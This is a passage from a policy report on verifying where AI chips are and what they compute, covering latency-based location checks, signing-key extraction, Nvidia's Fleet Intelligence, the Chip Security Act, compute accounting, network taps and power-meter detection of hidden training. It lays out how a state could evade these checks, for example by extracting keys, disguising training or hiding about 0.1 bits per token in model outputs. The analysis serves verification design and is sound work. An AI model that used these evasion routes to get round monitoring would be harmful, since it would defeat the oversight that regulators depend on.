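A round trip of 5 milliseconds (ms) puts the chip within 500 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and the equipment along the way causes delays. Using more servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

An owner can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A quick answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server, while a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. The server can reduce false alarms by sending many challenges and using the shortest response time.

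A careful verifier would also allow for two ways the owner could make a chip seem closer than it is. The owner could use microwave links, which carry signals through the air at nearly 300,000 km a second and which some financial traders use because they are faster than fiber. At that speed, 5 ms allows a distance of 750 km. The owner could also sign faster than the verifier expects. If the server subtracted 3 ms for signing and the owner could do it in 1 ms, the chip could be 200 km farther away than the calculation allowed.

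The method works well for a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore, about 2,000 km from Hainan in southern China. A chip in Hainan would need at least 20 ms to answer a server in Singapore over fiber, and at least 13 ms over any link, so an answer within 13 ms rules out mainland China. Hanoi is much harder because it is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a chip in Hanoi would have to answer a local server in about 1 ms, which is difficult over an ordinary internet connection.

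*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers locating chips by response time much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. An owner can fool a GPS receiver by broadcasting false satellite signals beside it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares response times with several alternatives, including video inspections and asking owners to mail in chips. It finds response times and physical inspections the most feasible, and expects response times to be cheaper as the number of chips grows. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that an owner could use AI to generate a false video feed.

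An international agreement would need to locate chips more precisely than export controls do. If a state moved chips from a declared data center to a secret one 30 km away, the round-trip time would change by only about 0.3 ms, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. Landmark servers also have to be fairly close to the chips. To check a site in central China, verifiers would need servers inside China, and they would have to be sure that nobody had moved those either.

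### What happens if the key leaks

A computer in Singapore could try to impersonate a chip in Shanghai. Without the chip's private key, it would have to forward each challenge to Shanghai and wait for the answer, and the delay would expose the relay. But if the owner extracted the key and copied it to the computer in Singapore, the answers would arrive on time wherever the chip was, because the method locates the key rather than the chip.

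Scher and Thiergart say the main security issue is protecting the chip's secret signing key. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it. Academic researchers with physical access to current server hardware have already extracted such keys and used them to sign false statements that passed as genuine. Manufacturers have mostly tried to protect these keys from remote hackers and dishonest software, but under an agreement the suspect would be the hardware's owner, who could keep it in a laboratory for years.

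Extracting the keys would still take work, because each chip has its own. If a technician needed eight hours per chip, extracting the keys from 10,000 chips would take 80,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people. That might deter a smuggler who wants a quick profit, but a government could easily afford the staff.

The method's value therefore depends on who is cheating. CSET concludes that location checks would give American investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but also that the checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Avellar argues that a check can be useful even if some people evade it. That is reasonable for export controls, but an AI treaty would need checks that withstand a state's best engineers, and response times alone probably would not.

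### What Nvidia and Congress require

Nvidia's existing location software, Fleet Intelligence, uses data from servers and the delay in their communications to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia introduced it as an opt-in service in 2025 and made it generally available, free of charge, in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

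On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the software. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records feed into Commerce Department audits.

| Measure | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attestation in recent Nvidia data center chips | Deployed |
| Fleet Intelligence for most Nvidia customers | Optional |
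| Fleet Intelligence for non-US companies that rent out Nvidia chips | Nvidia has announced a requirement |
| A security mechanism for advanced chips exported from the United States | Proposed in the Chip Security Act |

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is under 2% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. The new requirement should raise the share, and it covers the kind of company that has caused the most concern. If Megaspeed had been required to run the software from the start, Nvidia could have noticed the company's roughly 50,000 missing chips much sooner. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed the check because they had no working chips to sign an answer.

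Nvidia enforces the requirement mainly by controlling who can buy from it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies there must join its monitoring program to qualify as official partners. One supplier with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly adopt the software if that helped them get approved. Official approval gives no incentive to a buyer who gets chips through a smuggler.

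The legal requirement is still a proposal. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original options as export certificates, regular check-ins with a server, and software authentication. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, but Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easy to believe.

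In November, the act was one of three chip bills senators were considering for the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott approved attaching three chip export bills, presumably the same ones. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and they expected to publish the text within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

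Even if the Chip Security Act passes, chips may not have to report anything. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", but "periodic on-site audits" would count as one. Rehman objects that owners could prepare for audits held at predictable times. The alleged sticker-swapping in the Super Micro case supports this objection.

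China objected to tracking features long before Nvidia required them. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China would have good reason to distrust software that an American company writes and the Commerce Department uses for audits. CSET wants an independent body to run the landmark servers, but that body would need certification from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would do little to reassure Beijing. A treaty would need a system that both sides could examine and neither could control alone.

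### Recording and limiting use

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that little can be learned from a chip's location about who is using it or for what. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, but Fleet Intelligence has weakened that argument.

A chip could also keep a signed record of its activity, such as the total hours it runs or operations it performs. Verifiers would add up these totals and ask the owner to account for the time. At the utilization DeepSeek reported for V3, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours, or nearly a year on 10,000 H100s. If the owner could explain 90% of those chips' time over a year, the remaining 10% would be enough for only 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten data centers of this size could still reach 10²⁶ FLOP by combining their unexplained time, so verifiers would have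 to combine the records from every site.

Fleet Intelligence already collects some data about how chips are running, but an owner who controls the servers might falsify it. Existing attestation can prove a chip's identity and the state of its firmware, but not what the chip computed last month. MIRI expects trustworthy activity records to become possible once chips can resist tampering by a state.

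Offline licensing would go further by limiting how much a chip can be used. The chip would work only while it held a valid license, which a regulator would sign for a set number of hours or operations. Secure circuitry would count down the allowance, then stop the chip or slow it sharply until the owner installed a new license. The license is a small file, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection. If each license covered 30 days of operation, a stolen chip would be useless after at most 30 days of running.

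Offline licensing has an important advantage over location checks, because an owner could not escape it by refusing to report. But an owner who could reset the counter or forge a license would defeat it. Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate cards, which were designed to limit cryptocurrency mining, are a discouraging example. By 2022, miners had software that got around the limit on most models, and miners are far less capable than a government. Offline licensing is still a proposal, and it would be politically difficult because the issuer could shut down another country's data centers by withholding licenses.

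Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put these functions in a separate secure processor attached to the AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory for comparison with the work the owner had declared, or control which other chips the AI chip could exchange data with. An enclosure around both would destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering. "Flexible" means the parties could change the rules later without replacing the hardware. MIRI notes that such a processor has a much lighter workload than the AI chip and could be easier to make. A simpler processor should also be easier for each side to inspect.

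In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. They also warned that the great majority of the verification methods they examined needed years of research. Two years have now passed, but the estimate assumed that somebody would do the work. MIRI's March 2026 summary still calls the attached monitor a "proposed design" and gives no new date. By the same estimate, a well-funded project that started now would have a tested version by late 2028, and would then still have to fit it to millions of chips.

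### Chips that wouldn't report

Verification can only partly cover chips that have already been sold. IAPS thinks a software-only version of the location check is feasible and fairly cheap, so owners could add it to many chips already in data centers. Older chips have weaker security for attestation, or none, and would need an extra processor. The bigger problem is getting owners to cooperate, since anyone running smuggled chips is unlikely to install tracking software.

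A chip without power cannot answer a challenge either. Avellar notes that the method therefore reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers often divert them. American officials have used a cruder method at this stage, secretly putting tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging can follow a shipment to a warehouse, but it cannot follow the chips once somebody unpacks them.

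Chips also stop responding for innocent reasons, such as faults and maintenance. If a country has a million registered chips and 2% are unresponsive at any time, verifiers must account for 20,000 chips, which could fill two secret 10 MW data centers. Inspectors would have to see at least some of these chips in person. CSET likewise recommends combining response times with physical inspections.

Chips from manufacturers outside the scheme are a larger gap. American law can require tracking on the chips Nvidia exports, but not on Huawei's Ascend chips. China would have to agree to add a similar mechanism to its own chips, and even then, a state that controls the manufacturer could copy each chip's private key at the factory without having to extract it from the chip. Other countries could trust the reports from those chips only if they had also checked how the factory created the keys, and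 China could reasonably demand to check how Nvidia's keys are created.

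## Checking a declared training run from inside

A chip's reports about itself are hard to trust when its owner can tamper with it for years, so many proposals also put inspectors and independent instruments inside the data center. Suppose a state declares a site with 100,000 H100s, says it is using them to serve users and not to train a new model, and lets inspectors in. At the utilization DeepSeek reported for V3, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days.

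According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to check both that the declared work took place as described and that the chips did nothing else. The second check is harder because the operator would keep any secret work out of the log.

### Adding up the hours

The inspectors would start by counting the chips and installing cameras so that none can arrive or leave unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if inspectors had access to the building. An accurate count matters because the next step, compute accounting, compares the declared work with the most the chips could have done. That comparison would be worthless if the inspectors had missed ten thousand chips.

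In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. The operator's log might account for them like this:

| Entry in the log | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving users | 48 million |
| Idle | 15 million |
| Maintenance and faults | 3 million |
| Unexplained | 6 million |
| Total | 72 million |

Avellar converts chip-hours into operations by multiplying peak speed, utilization, active seconds and the number of chips. At V3's utilization, 6 million chip-hours come to about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to pretrain V3 twice. At 6 million chip-hours a month, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take a little over 13 months.

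But the operator may also have lied about the explained hours. If the "idle" chips were working, and the operator could have served the same users in 36 million hours instead of 48 million, the hidden total rises to 33 million. The state could then reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under two and a half months. The inspectors need to know whether the chips were idle and how few hours the declared work could have taken. Baker and colleagues say that estimating a cluster's best achievable efficiency is an open research problem.

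### Fingerprinting the traffic

The log is more useful if the operator can't rewrite it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that taps every cable between the data center and the outside world. It computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator stores the data. Months later, the inspectors can pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. If the operator supplies different data, the hashes won't match.

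Each side would worry that the other had rigged the device, so the design uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber and give each side a copy. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can check the device's output without relying on a processor the operator supplied.

The device also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. It overwrites unused fields in each packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the fields nor the timing can carry a signal. Messages hidden in the answers themselves are harder to remove. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of text, at an assumed 2,000 tokens per chip per second. For 100,000 chips, that is 20 megabits a second. At that rate, the operator could send out a model the size of Meituan's LongCat-2.0,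 which takes up 3.2 terabytes, in about 15 days.

That estimate assumes all the chips are serving users at full capacity, which would leave none for training. Still, a tap on the outside cables only makes it harder to get the results of a secret training run out, and can't stop the run itself. The tap also depends on guards and cameras to rule out other routes, such as a hidden radio transmitter.

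Nobody had built the device when the paper appeared in April 2026. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built hardware that scrubs packets at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. If each token generates about 200 bytes of traffic, as they assume, this site would produce up to 3.5 petabytes a day, which would be affordable to store.

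### Running the work again

Fingerprints show that a record is unchanged, but the record could have been false from the start. To check its accuracy, inspectors can choose a logged answer at random, load the declared model and the user's request onto a separate trusted cluster, and generate the answer again. If the state had served a different model, the two answers would usually differ.

Inspectors need to check only a small sample of the serving entries. If an eighth of the entries were false, 23 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. If only 1% were false, it would take about 300 checks. Inventing entries is also of limited use to a cheat, because they have to contain answers that the declared model really gives, and generating those takes nearly as much computing as serving a user. Exaggerating how long real answers took would work better, so the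 inspectors should also time the re-run on the same type of chip.

Small numerical differences complicate the comparison. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. When two next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

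Inspectors could tolerate small mismatches, but that tolerance leaves room for the 0.1 hidden bits per token. A better solution is to make the calculation repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues point out that answers are already bit-for-bit identical when the hardware, software and batch of requests are the same. DeepSeek has released software for V4 that keeps results the same even when the batch changes, reportedly with little loss of speed. The operator would have to log the software versions, batches and random seeds, and the inspectors would need matching chips. Re-running 0.1% of the site's work would take about 100 of those chips.

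If the state also declared some training, such as adapting an existing model, the inspectors could check it, but only in pieces. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest training runs from different random starting points produce different, equally valid models, so there is no single correct result to compare against. But inspectors can repeat a few consecutive steps from a recorded starting point and get the same result, apart from rounding differences.

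Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system on this principle and tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It records a fingerprint of the model at every update and replays randomly chosen steps. In a test on the largest model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't break into the program that signs the records. That assumption is reasonable for checking researchers' claims, which is what the system was designed for, but a state that controls the hardware would be a much more capable opponent.

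### What a power meter can rule out

Power meters offer a check that doesn't depend on the operator's records. They are good at exposing a false claim that chips were idle, but much worse at measuring how much work busy chips did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 varied about 25-fold. Most of the variation came from the number format, but the values being multiplied also made nearly a twofold difference. An operator could do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else.

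They expressed the most work an operator could hide as a share of the chip's full capacity in the declared number format:

| What the inspectors know or assume | Most that could be hidden |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
| Also that hidden work costs as much energy as running a real language model | 7.1% |
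| Also that the chips stay in use throughout | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because hidden work could use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. These are worst cases that might not be achievable with any single schedule. But in a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity without increasing total energy use. The lower figures also hold only if inspectors know the chips' clock speed, which no method ready for use can reliably measure.

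If the 5.9% result carried over from one A100 to 100,000 H100s, the operator could hide about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations in a year and cross the 10²⁶ threshold in under seven months. A power meter alone therefore isn't enough to enforce that threshold at a site this large.

Limiting bandwidth is more direct. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Text needs very little bandwidth, but chips training a large model together must exchange very large updates. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, one full set of updates for LongCat-2.0 would take about seven hours. Each group could still train alone, but 128 H100s would complete less than half of V3's pretraining in a year.

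Scher and Thiergart consider these limits especially promising because they need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. The main threat is progress in training methods that exchange data rarely or compress it heavily. Inspectors would also have to make sure nobody adds a faster cable.

### Experiments that tell training from inference

Inspectors may not need to measure all the work if they can recognize training. Inference, or running a finished model, only computes predictions, while training also updates the model's parameters. The extra steps change the chip's power draw, and four experiments in 2026 tested whether the difference is detectable.

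In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as temperature, memory use and power. Their program worked across nine types of chip, but an operator who controls the software could falsify the readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200. The parameter update was the easiest part of training to recognize.

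Both programs learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. This suits the scenario well because the inspectors wouldn't have to anticipate every disguise. The fourth experiment, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), simulated a meter on a whole data center and looked for the synchronized power swings of a large training run, which repeat about once a second.

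| Experiment | Evidence | Main result | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88% of one disguise caught, at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200 | All 188 hidden training episodes caught | None caught when the reference recordings were incomplete in a particular way |
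| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power data | At least 96% of undisguised training caught in five-minute windows | Up to 73% of windows missed, but at least 87% of runs caught within a day |

The hardest disguise for the first two programs to detect was fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters, mixed with ordinary inference. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. To evade the simulated site meter, the operator had to vary the amount of work in each step so much that small-scale training needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

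These results are encouraging, but none comes from a real data center with thousands of chips. The simulation assumes that power fluctuations reach the meter unchanged, so batteries like those at Colossus 2 could make the method fail. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters, about one ten-thousandth the size of LongCat-2.0.

False alarms would also multiply with the number of chips monitored. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. Inspectors could instead put probes on 100 random chips and still be almost certain to include part of any training run that used a tenth of the site's chips. But the operator must not know which chips have probes, or it would train on the others.

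Monitors that learn from permitted work can also fail without warning. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors make their reference recordings, the monitor may learn to accept training as normal. Kimpson recommends supervising these recordings and later running known training to check that the alarm still works. These steps don't guarantee detection. In one test, the monitor recognized ordinary training but missed training that ran alongside inference.

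### Keeping models and code secret

Re-running work requires the declared model, users' requests and the operator's code, all of which the state would be very reluctant to give to a rival. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a separate data center, where both sides would verify the building, the hardware and the software before any confidential data went in. The operator would then send encrypted models and records, an agreed program would test them, and only the result would come out.

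The test result can be as short as "pass" or "fail". A million such answers amount to 125 kilobytes, far too little to steal a 3.2-terabyte model. The inspectors could also keep their test questions from the operator, who might otherwise prepare the model to pass. Both sides would study the testing program in advance to make sure it could reveal only the result.

Some chips already have Confidential Computing, which is supposed to let a program use encrypted data without exposing it to the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organization, but they expect that attackers could break current versions. A jointly verified data center would therefore need physical guards from both sides, and probably a location that neither controls alone. Scher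 and Thiergart call building such a facility "a tall order".

### When training consists mostly of answering

Reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, makes the state's claim harder to test. If 80,000 chips generated answers and 20,000 updated the model, most of the site would be doing the same calculations it would do to serve users. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings include several kinds of fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and Kimpson's don't include it either. Their methods might still detect the 20,000 chips updating the model, but probably couldn't distinguish the other 80,000 from ordinary inference.

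Bandwidth limits would also be less effective, because the answers are only text. The operator would still have to send each new version of the model to the groups of chips that generate the answers, but these transfers could be much less frequent than the updates chips exchange in pretraining.

Compute accounting and re-running work better here, because they don't depend on what the calculations look like. A secretly updated model would soon give different answers from the declared one. If the operator logged its practice questions as users' requests, inspectors could check whether those questions had arrived through the tapped cables. If it left them out, millions of chip-hours would be missing from the log.

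A careful state could get around this by dividing the work between two sites. A front company could send questions to the declared data center as a paying customer, collect the answers, and use them to train a different model at a hidden site. Every answer would reproduce perfectly because the declared model had written it. Inspectors might notice a customer who asked for millions of solutions to math problems, but many legitimate AI developers buy the same thing.

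A treaty would have to decide whether generating answers for reinforcement learning counts as training. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a separate limit on post-training and allows monitored runs to use only approved methods. If the limit covered only the computing used to update a model, a state could do most of its reinforcement learning without counting it toward the limit. If the limit also covered generating the answers, inspectors would have to know what happened to answers after they left the building.

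### How ready the six layers are

Baker and colleagues group verification methods into six layers, each of which could in principle check both declared and undeclared work:

| Layer | Use at the declared site | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Some features are common, but not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Need research and, in the strongest versions, redesigned hardware |
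| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Check that re-run work adds up to the site's total activity | Need research, new sensors and trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports of secret training | Ready to implement |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and hacking | In use for other purposes |

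They expect that it will be possible to circumvent the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The human layers could start with little preparation. Adding layers helps only if they cover the same gaps, because a cheating state will look for the task that inspectors do worst.

The Oxford report sounds more optimistic, finding that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative advances in technology, even if states can train models across many small sites and algorithms improve quickly. But the agreements it considers verifiable today mostly involve sharing knowledge, chips or other resources. This scenario requires rules about what data centers compute, which the report considers unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

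That forecast is plausible, since most of the components exist in some form and power measurements worked better in the 2026 experiments than Scher and Thiergart had expected. But there is a big difference between a probe on one H200 and a system that a hostile state has failed to defeat across 100,000 chips. Gargiulo and Kulp also expect their probes to need continuous on-site supervision, which would add to the cost. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and tests by hostile experts, and a single server with a network tap would be enough to start.

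Until such systems exist, more intrusive inspections can partly replace them, because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, physical access often makes up for missing technology. A state that really was only serving users could let inspectors watch the halls permanently, disconnect the fast cables between groups of chips, and interview the engineers. It would lose some secrecy and flexibility, so it might refuse even if it had nothing to hide.

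## The stages compared

Inspectors inside a data center can learn far more than a satellite can, but they need the state's consent and see only the sites it declares. Every stage of the supply chain involves a similar trade-off. Research into better ways to train models also belongs in the comparison, because better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a violation.

Each cell shows which of the five questions (existence, place, quantity, owner and use) a method can help answer. The word in brackets indicates whether the suspected state must consent. "Partly" marks evidence from records that a government or company could withhold.

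| Stage | Satellite imagery | Trade data | Filings and permits | Teardowns | On-chip mechanisms | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Existence, place (no) | Quantity of imported machines (partly) | Existence, place, owner (partly) | Existence, owner, use (no) | Nothing | All but the dies' owner (yes) |
| Packaging and memory | Place (no) | Place, rough quantity (partly) | Rough quantity (partly) | Existence, owner (no) | Nothing | All but the chips' final owner (yes) |
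| Sale and shipment | Nothing | First destination, rough quantity (partly) | Quantity, owner (partly) | Existence (no) | Existence, place, quantity (yes) | Existence, place, quantity (yes) |
| Construction | Existence, place, rough quantity (no) | Existence, at best (partly) | Existence, place, quantity, owner (partly) | Nothing | Nothing | All but future use (yes) |
| Power draw | Rough quantity (no) | Nothing | Quantity, owner (partly) | Nothing | Quantity (yes) | Quantity, some use (yes) |
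| Training runs | Nothing | Nothing | Existence, owner, rough quantity (partly) | Nothing | Quantity, use (yes) | Quantity, use (yes) |
| Research | Nothing | Nothing | Existence, if published (partly) | Existence, for chip design only (no) | Existence, on monitored chips (yes) | Existence, use, at declared organizations (yes) |

In the table's fabrication row, a teardown can identify the company that runs the fab ("owner") and prove that the fab makes AI dies ("use"). In the construction row, trade data can at best suggest that a region has an unknown data center. The "yes" for on-chip mechanisms covers both the manufacturer, which has to build the feature, and the owner, which has to leave it on. The last two cells in the training row are optimistic because they depend on equipment that nobody has yet tested against a hostile state.

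### Late evidence and shared sources

Outside the two columns that require consent, "use" appears only once, for teardowns of AI dies. Outsiders can photograph a building or buy a chip, but a computation leaves almost no evidence outside the data center. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore finds that unilateral methods are of limited value for checking rules about computations.

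Much of the evidence also comes too late to prevent a violation. TechInsights found the TSMC die in Huawei's processor only after TSMC had made millions of these dies, and 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days. Construction is the main exception. Huawei's Horinger site was visibly under construction for about 20 months before the first building started running.

OpenAI's data on pretraining loss is another example of late evidence. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, and in November 2026 OpenAI published it for 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since February than in 2022 to 2025. Outsiders could measure this change only about nine months after it began, and only because OpenAI chose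 to publish the data. Companies rarely do so, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own curve.

Several methods can also fail at once. If a government classified its permits, company accounts and customs figures, most of the 11 cells marked "partly" would go blank, although other countries' trade records would remain. Satellites would still work, but they would be less useful because Epoch AI usually learns where to point them from news reports and company announcements.

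An analyst who counts such sources as independent will be overconfident. When three sources each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8% if they are independent. It is 20% if two of them repeat the third, as the utility's notice about the Ajman data center probably repeated the developer's plan.

### What inspectors could see and outsiders can't

Outsiders can't tell how a fab divides its wafers among customers or what a data center is computing, but the companies know, and inspectors could ask to see their records. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has already had this kind of access on a small scale, when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the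 evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

Under a treaty, the inspectors might report to the governments whose developers would benefit. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it, so even inspectors with full access could disagree about what they had seen.

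Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more routine check on how companies use their chips. Each company would log every chip-hour it used, along with who ran the work, on which model and with what data. It would classify the work by whether it could make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In the paper's example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut research on capabilities from 66% of its computing to 20%.

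Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, for instance by using outside chips or mislabeling research. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That is easily accurate enough to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%. But for a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 H100-equivalents. At the utilization DeepSeek reported for V3, those could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 55 days. The audit could therefore confirm that a company had changed its priorities without ruling out one large secret training run.

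### What only new hardware could reveal

Even a cooperative owner may be unable to use its existing chips to prove where they are or that their activity records are trustworthy. Baker and colleagues think insecure chips may have to be replaced.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that the location check must always be on, so that a chip works only while it can prove where it is. If owners can switch the check off, verifiers learn where honest owners' chips are but little about the rest. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence doesn't meet that standard, and neither does an agreement that covers only chips sold after it takes effect.

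### What no proposed method can reliably find

The planned technologies could not detect small undeclared clusters even if they all worked. The smallest clusters that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would monitor have 16 H100s and draw roughly 16 kilowatts. Chip registries could stop new chips from reaching such a cluster, but they would not reveal chips that are already hidden. The draft treaty proposes interviews with researchers, hardware vendors and air-conditioning technicians to help find undeclared sites. A cluster this small might involve five people. If each has the 0.1% yearly chance of talking assumed earlier, the chance of a leak in any year would be about 0.5%.

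**Copied model weights.** A finished model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which cost almost nothing to copy. A top open model's weights take up around 1 terabyte, according to Barnett, so they would fit on a portable drive or cross a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in about 80 seconds. Training also routinely produces many copies, because developers spread the weights over many chips and save them repeatedly in case something fails.

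A state that had deleted every copy of a model would have no way to prove it, because someone might have copied the model before inspectors began monitoring the data center's connections. The developer might also extract the weights from secure hardware, which would be easier for it than for an outside attacker. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. It matters because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few, which is far too small for satellites or electricity records to detect.

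**Research.** An idea for a better training method is even smaller than a model, and a researcher can carry it in their head. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing power was needed to develop them. Researchers limited to eight H100s, the number in a single server, could still have developed half of the innovations.

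That figure probably exaggerates what a tiny laboratory can achieve, because the innovations were not equally valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both changes bring larger gains in larger training runs.

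Researchers also need bigger experiments to find out which ideas keep working at scale. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that this makes serious research easier to detect, but the benefit is limited because large experiments can run at sites too small for satellites to recognize reliably. A thousand H100s draw about 1 MW, a tenth of what the smallest reliably recognizable site draws, and in 33 days they could do about 30% of the computing used to pretrain V3.

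### How verifiers might monitor research

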